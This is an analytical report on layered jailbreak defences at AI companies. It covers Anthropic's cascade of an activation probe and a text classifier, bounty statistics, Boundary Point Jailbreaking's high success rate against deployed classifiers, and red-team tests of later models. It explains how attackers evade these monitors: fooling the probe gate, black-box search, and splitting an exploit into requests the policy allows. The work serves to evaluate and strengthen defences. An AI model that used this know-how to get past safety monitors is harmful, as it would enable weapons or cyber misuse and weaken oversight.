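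The increases in computation were measured using attackers with full access to the model, and ten hours on one graphics processor would not deter anyone capable of running such an attack. The same increase could matter more against a closed model, where an attacker has to send every attempt to the company. A defence that made Boundary Point Jailbreaking 13 times as expensive against Anthropic's system would raise the price from $330 to only about $4,300, but the attacker would have to send more than eight million queries without the company noticing. Nobody has yet measured whether any of these defences causes such an increase for an attacker who sees only the company's responses.

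## Systems that combine activation detectors with text classifiers

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI run activation detectors on models that the public can use. Anthropic and OpenAI pair them with a slower second check, so that the detectors' false alarms don't directly interrupt users. Anthropic has published the most about such a system, including how often paid attackers got past it.

### Anthropic's two-stage system

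In the design that Cunningham and colleagues described in January 2026, a linear probe reads Claude Sonnet 4.5's activations and scores every exchange while the model writes. If the score stays below a threshold, the answer goes out and no other classifier reads it. The score crossed the threshold in about 5.5% of traffic. In those cases, an exchange classifier that Anthropic fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5 reads the text, and the system decides on a weighted sum of the two raw scores:

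$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\,z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}$$

The probe therefore helps decide whether to block an exchange, as well as choosing what the text classifier reads. Suppose the system blocks an exchange when the sum is above zero, and an attacker has added text that lowers the classifier's score from +3 to −3. If the probe still gives the exchange +4, the sum is 2.2 − 1.35 = 0.85, and the system blocks it.

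The design is cheap because the first stage costs almost nothing. Anthropic's previous cascade began with a small text classifier, about a third as expensive as the second one, which read everything and passed on about 10% of traffic. If running the second classifier on all traffic costs 1 unit, the two cascades cost roughly

$$\tfrac{1}{3} + 0.10 \approx 0.43 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0 + 0.055 = 0.055$$

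The ratio is 7.9, which matches the eightfold saving that Cunningham and colleagues report. The new system uses 3.5% as much compute as their version of the original pair of input and output classifiers. Anthropic estimates that it would add about 1% to the compute needed to serve Claude Opus 4.

From December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026, Anthropic ran the system on Sonnet 4.5's traffic as a shadow deployment, scoring real exchanges without acting on them. It would have refused 0.05% of queries. Anthropic compares this with 0.38% for its first system, but that comparison favors the new system, because when Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt the first one with newer thresholds and training data, it refused only 0.073% of production queries. The single exchange classifier refused 0.038%, and the cascade of two text classifiers refused 0.036%, so the version with the probe refused somewhat more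 than the system it was meant to replace. The measurements come from different periods, and the probe may not be the reason for the difference, but the new system's clear advantage is that it uses less compute, not that it raises fewer false alarms.

### How often paid attackers succeeded

Anthropic paid outsiders to attack all four systems by trying to get answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Cunningham and colleagues counted a "high-risk vulnerability" whenever one attack got detailed enough answers to more than five of the questions. The last column of the table counts attacks that got answers to all eight.

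| System | Guarded model | High-risk vulnerabilities | Queries | Rate per thousand queries | 95% interval for the rate | All eight answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input and output classifiers | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.0187 | 0.010 to 0.032 | 4 |
| One exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.0088 | 0.001 to 0.032 | 1 |
| Cascade of two text classifiers | Claude Opus 4 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.0088 | 0.003 to 0.021 | 0 |
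| Cascade of probe and text classifier | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.0051 | 0.0001 to 0.028 | 0 |

The system with the probe has the lowest rate, and Cunningham and colleagues call it the most robust of the four. But the rate rests on a single vulnerability. The intervals in the table, which are not in the paper, treat vulnerabilities as independent random events that follow a Poisson distribution. For one observed event, the upper limit is the expected number μ at which seeing one or none would have only a 2.5% chance:

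$$e^{-\mu}(1+\mu) = 0.025 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \mu \approx 5.57$$

Dividing by 198 thousand queries gives 0.028 per thousand. That is well inside the interval for the original pair of classifiers.

Overlapping intervals don't prove that two rates are equal, so a direct comparison is useful. The original pair of classifiers and the system with the probe had a combined 14 vulnerabilities in 893,000 queries. If the two systems were equally easy to break, there would be about a 15% chance that no more than one of the 14 fell among the probe system's 198,000 queries. The comparison between the two cascades is the most relevant to the probe, and the same calculation there gives about 51%. A result this lopsided would therefore occur about half the time even if replacing the small text classifier with a probe had made no difference. The data are also compatible with the probe having made the system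 weaker.

The real uncertainty is even larger because vulnerabilities are not discovered independently. One skilled person can find several, and that person might not take part in a given round.

Anthropic also changed the rules between rounds. For both cascades, it replaced four of the eight questions, gave participants sample questions with the grading rubrics, and raised the top reward to $35,000. These changes should have helped the attackers, which makes the later systems look better. But Anthropic stopped charging queries against participants' credits, which may have led them to send more queries for each success. It cut the rewards for attacks that answered only some of the questions, so participants had less reason to report them.

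The guarded models also differed. Cunningham and colleagues argue that this hardly affects their comparison of the first two systems, because the classifiers determine most of a system's robustness. That argument is weaker for a probe, which reads the guarded model's activations and could do better or worse on another model.

Participants spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the system with the probe, and the person who found the one successful attack reported that it took 30 hours. Successful attacks on the cascade of two text classifiers took an average of 33 hours to find. No participant found an attack on either cascade that answered all eight questions, but experts working outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the cascade of text classifiers, using automated tools and a lot of effort. The zeros in the table therefore apply only to this group of people under these rules,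 and a more determined group might have broken the probe system too.

### What the probe lets through

A cascade has a weak point that the weighted sum cannot repair: if the probe passes an exchange, the text classifier never reads it. Suppose that the probe forwards a share g of attacks, and that the second stage catches a share s of the attacks it receives. The system as a whole catches

$$\text{recall} = g \times s$$

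With g at 98% and s at 95%, the cascade's recall is 93.1%. If the company instead ran the text classifier on everything, and it also caught 95% of the attacks that the probe lets through, recall would be 95%. The cascade therefore raises the share of missed attacks from 5% to 6.9%. The loss would be smaller if the text classifier would miss most of the attacks that the probe lets through anyway. On a fixed set of attacks, the loss can't exceed the 2% that the probe lets through.

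A company could also run both detectors on everything and let either of them block. The probe would then need a much stricter threshold, because its flags would interrupt users directly. Suppose that it catches 80% of attacks at that threshold, and that its misses are independent of the text classifier's. Together they catch

$$1 - (1-0.80)(1-0.95) = 99\%$$

Suppose an attacker finds a writing style that halves the probe's recall at every threshold but doesn't affect the text classifier.

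| Arrangement | Attacks caught before | Attacks caught after |
|---|---|---|
| Cascade | 93.1% | 46.6% |
| Text classifier reads everything | 95% | 95% |
| Both read everything, either can block | 99% | 97% |

An attacker has to evade both detectors when both check everything, but only the probe in a cascade, where the text classifier checks only what the probe flags. A company that adds a probe as a gate may therefore end up with a system that is only as hard to evade as the probe, and probes have done badly against attackers who target them with full access.

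Companies accept this because it saves compute. A text classifier that read all traffic would need about 18 times as much compute as one that reads 5.5% of it. By Anthropic's figures, that would raise the extra cost of serving Opus 4 from about 1% to roughly 18%. Cunningham and colleagues also found that, on their fixed collection of attacks, a cascade could do better than the Haiku classifier reading everything, with a hundredth of the compute. Presumably the probe's contribution to the final score more than made up for the exchanges it failed to forward. However, the collection contained no attacks on the probe.

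Two features of the design make the gate harder to beat than an ordinary probe. It forwards about 110 times as much traffic to the text classifier as the whole system refuses, so an attacker has to lower the probe's score much further than if the probe blocked traffic itself. Most ordinary traffic has nothing to do with pathogens or nerve agents, so even an innocent-looking discussion of them will probably cross the threshold. The attacker also can't easily tell which stage was responsible for a result, because an answer the probe passed looks the same as one the text classifier cleared, unless the second stage causes a noticeable delay.

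### Boundary Point Jailbreaking against the deployed system

Boundary Point Jailbreaking is the most effective published attack on Anthropic's classifiers, but in its first test, which cost $330, it beat text classifiers that were running without a probe. Davies and colleagues attacked the classifiers protecting Sonnet 4.5 as they stood on November 27, 2025. Anthropic started its trial of the probe four days later, and even then the probe's scores had no effect on users.

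In May 2026, Zhu and colleagues published a retest from inside Anthropic. One run of the search produced 135 versions of the added text, and they chose one at random for each of 25 harmful biology prompts so that the result wouldn't depend on a single version. Between 23 and 25 of the 25 exchanges (92% to 100%) got past the company's latest deployed classifier, depending on whether the guarded model was Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 or Opus 4.6. With so few prompts, the true rate behind the lowest result could be anywhere from about 74% to 99%. Another attack, which plants misleading context for the classifier, got through 84% of the time on two of the models.

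It is unclear whether the classifier in this retest included a probe. Zhu and colleagues call it the "deployed bio exchange classifier", which sounds like a single text classifier. They also used it to score the finished exchanges from all three models, whereas a probe would have needed a separate version for each model. But Cunningham and colleagues use "exchange classifier" for both their probe and the systems that contain it, and by May the trial of the probe had been over for four months. The retest shows that a safeguard Anthropic relied on in the spring of 2026 was still vulnerable to an attack the company had known about for months, but it is not evidence that activation detectors failed or that they were missing.

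Anthropic has also studied defences against this attack. According to Davies and colleagues' summary of its early findings, probes "may be more resistant" than text classifiers, possibly because it is harder to find added text that fools them. This is the closest to direct evidence on how probes handle black-box search on a commercial model, but it comes without numbers and from the company that built the probes. If the classifier in the May retest contained a probe, any extra resistance was not enough to stop the attack.

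The same analysis suggests two other measures. Training a classifier on successful attack texts may help it recognise new ones. A company may also gain robustness by choosing at random between two similar classifiers for each query, even if each is vulnerable by itself. This would disrupt an attacker's search, since a change to the text might seem to help only because the other classifier judged it.

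### Reviewing accounts instead of exchanges

Attackers who have to search for a jailbreak leave evidence in the form of flagged queries. Boundary Point Jailbreaking can't avoid being flagged, because it learns from borderline cases. The attack sent about 660,000 queries to Anthropic's system, so even if the classifier flagged only a tenth of them, the attacker would have accumulated about 66,000 flags.

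An ordinary user collects almost none. At a flag rate of 0.05%, someone who sends 1,000 queries can expect half a flag, and the chance of five or more is

$$1 - e^{-0.5}\sum_{k=0}^{4}\frac{0.5^k}{k!} \approx 0.00017$$

or about 1 in 5,800. To keep every account below five flags, the attacker in this example would need more than 16,000 accounts.

Real users differ more than this calculation assumes. A virologist whose queries trigger the classifier 1% of the time would get ten flags in 1,000 queries without doing anything wrong. A high count should therefore lead to human review, as it does at OpenAI for accounts that often trigger its monitors, rather than an automatic ban.

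Anthropic's bounty programme gives some idea of how well the flag rate separates attackers from everyone else. Some participants used their free access for other purposes, so Cunningham and colleagues counted queries only from users who had more than 5% of their queries refused, a hundred times the rate in the shadow deployment. Those who attacked the system with the probe had at least 9,900 queries refused in total and found one serious vulnerability. On normal accounts, many of them would probably have faced review or a ban first.

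Probes suit this kind of review because they score every exchange with almost no extra computation, including the ones they let through. A company can look for accounts that repeatedly come close to the threshold as well as those that cross it. Anthropic already uses linear probes for both monitoring and blocking, and it used traffic they had flagged to build a test for its September 2026 models. Review still can't stop someone who reuses an attack that another person has already developed.

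### Activation detectors in current models

Google runs probes on public versions of Gemini to detect misuse such as cyberattacks, and Kramár and colleagues report that their experiments informed these probes. They also found that pairing a probe with a prompted language model gave the best accuracy for the compute used. Anthropic's researchers arrived at much the same combination.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra also uses a cascade, in which activation classifiers only pause an answer for a separate check. Answers that aren't paused skip that check, but OpenAI's topic classifier may still catch them.

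Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (September 1, 2026) gives the most detailed recent account of such a system. To prevent cyberattacks, Anthropic uses a probe to screen all of Fable 5.1's traffic and forward anything related to cybersecurity to a text classifier. The outputs of the probe and the classifier together determine whether to block the exchange. Anthropic trained the classifiers on harmful exchanges, versions of them altered to resemble jailbreaks, and attacks from its own automated attackers, with extra weight on long agent tasks.

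The probe here only has to recognise a subject, which is easier than judging whether a request is malicious. This is a sensible division of labour, because probes in other tests recognised sensitive subjects well but confused harmful requests with harmless ones on the same subject. It also makes the gate harder to evade, since inventing an innocent reason for wanting an exploit doesn't hide that the conversation is about exploits.

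Broad safeguards interrupt more people. According to early data from Anthropic quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, fewer than 5% of sessions with Fable 5 switched to the weaker model. At the 0.05% rate from the Sonnet 4.5 trial, about 0.5% of ten-exchange sessions would be interrupted. Sonnet's system covered only weapons of mass destruction, whereas Fable's also covers cybersecurity, and many of its users are programmers. Anthropic expects Fable 5.1 to raise fewer false alarms than Fable 5 did at launch, but still more than Claude Opus 5.

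Several outside groups tested these safeguards. In July, Poireault reported Anthropic's statement that researchers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had called the revised safeguards on Fable 5 "extraordinarily strong", a verdict that reached the public without figures. For Fable 5.1, the system card gives more detail:

| Tester | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Trajectory Labs | About 74 hours, over 6,500 requests | No working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone, no universal jailbreak |
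| 10a Labs | Over 6,700 automated and manual prompts | Nothing that could serve as a weapon |
| Gray Swan, 24 known vulnerabilities | Automated attacker | Vulnerabilities identified, which the policy allows, but no working exploits |
| Gray Swan, 200 harmful or dual-use questions | Automated attacker | Useful answers to 2 dual-use questions |

Anthropic also ran its own automated attacker, which could make 400 calls to the model, see which ones the safeguards blocked, and return to an earlier point in the conversation to try something else. Fable 5.1 resisted these attacks about as well as Fable 5. The company concludes that jailbreaking the safeguards is "extremely difficult, though not impossible".

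These are good results, but the tests were small compared with the attacks that have succeeded. Trajectory Labs and 10a Labs sent about 13,200 requests between them, a fiftieth of what Boundary Point Jailbreaking needed. At the rate in Anthropic's bounty programme, that many queries against its original pair of text classifiers would have found about 0.25 serious vulnerabilities on average, with a 78% chance of finding none. The comparison is rough, because contracted specialists are presumably better than the average bounty hunter and cybersecurity is a different subject. The testers also attacked the whole system, with the model's refusals, the probe and the text classifier all in place, so we can't tell from the results how much the probe contributed.

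Testers partly succeeded by splitting attacks into requests that Anthropic's policy allows, such as a request for a fix for a flaw and a test for the fix. Trajectory Labs reported 11 candidate breaks, 10 of which used this method. In those 10, the testers never told Fable 5.1 the target or the goal. The safeguards blocked requests that stated the goal. Four of the 10 attempts ended in a working exploit, and in each of the four a less capable model supplied the critical steps. Anthropic expects that weaker models could have produced comparable material without Fable's help. The probe had little to detect in these conversations because Fable 5.1 was answering ordinary programming questions.
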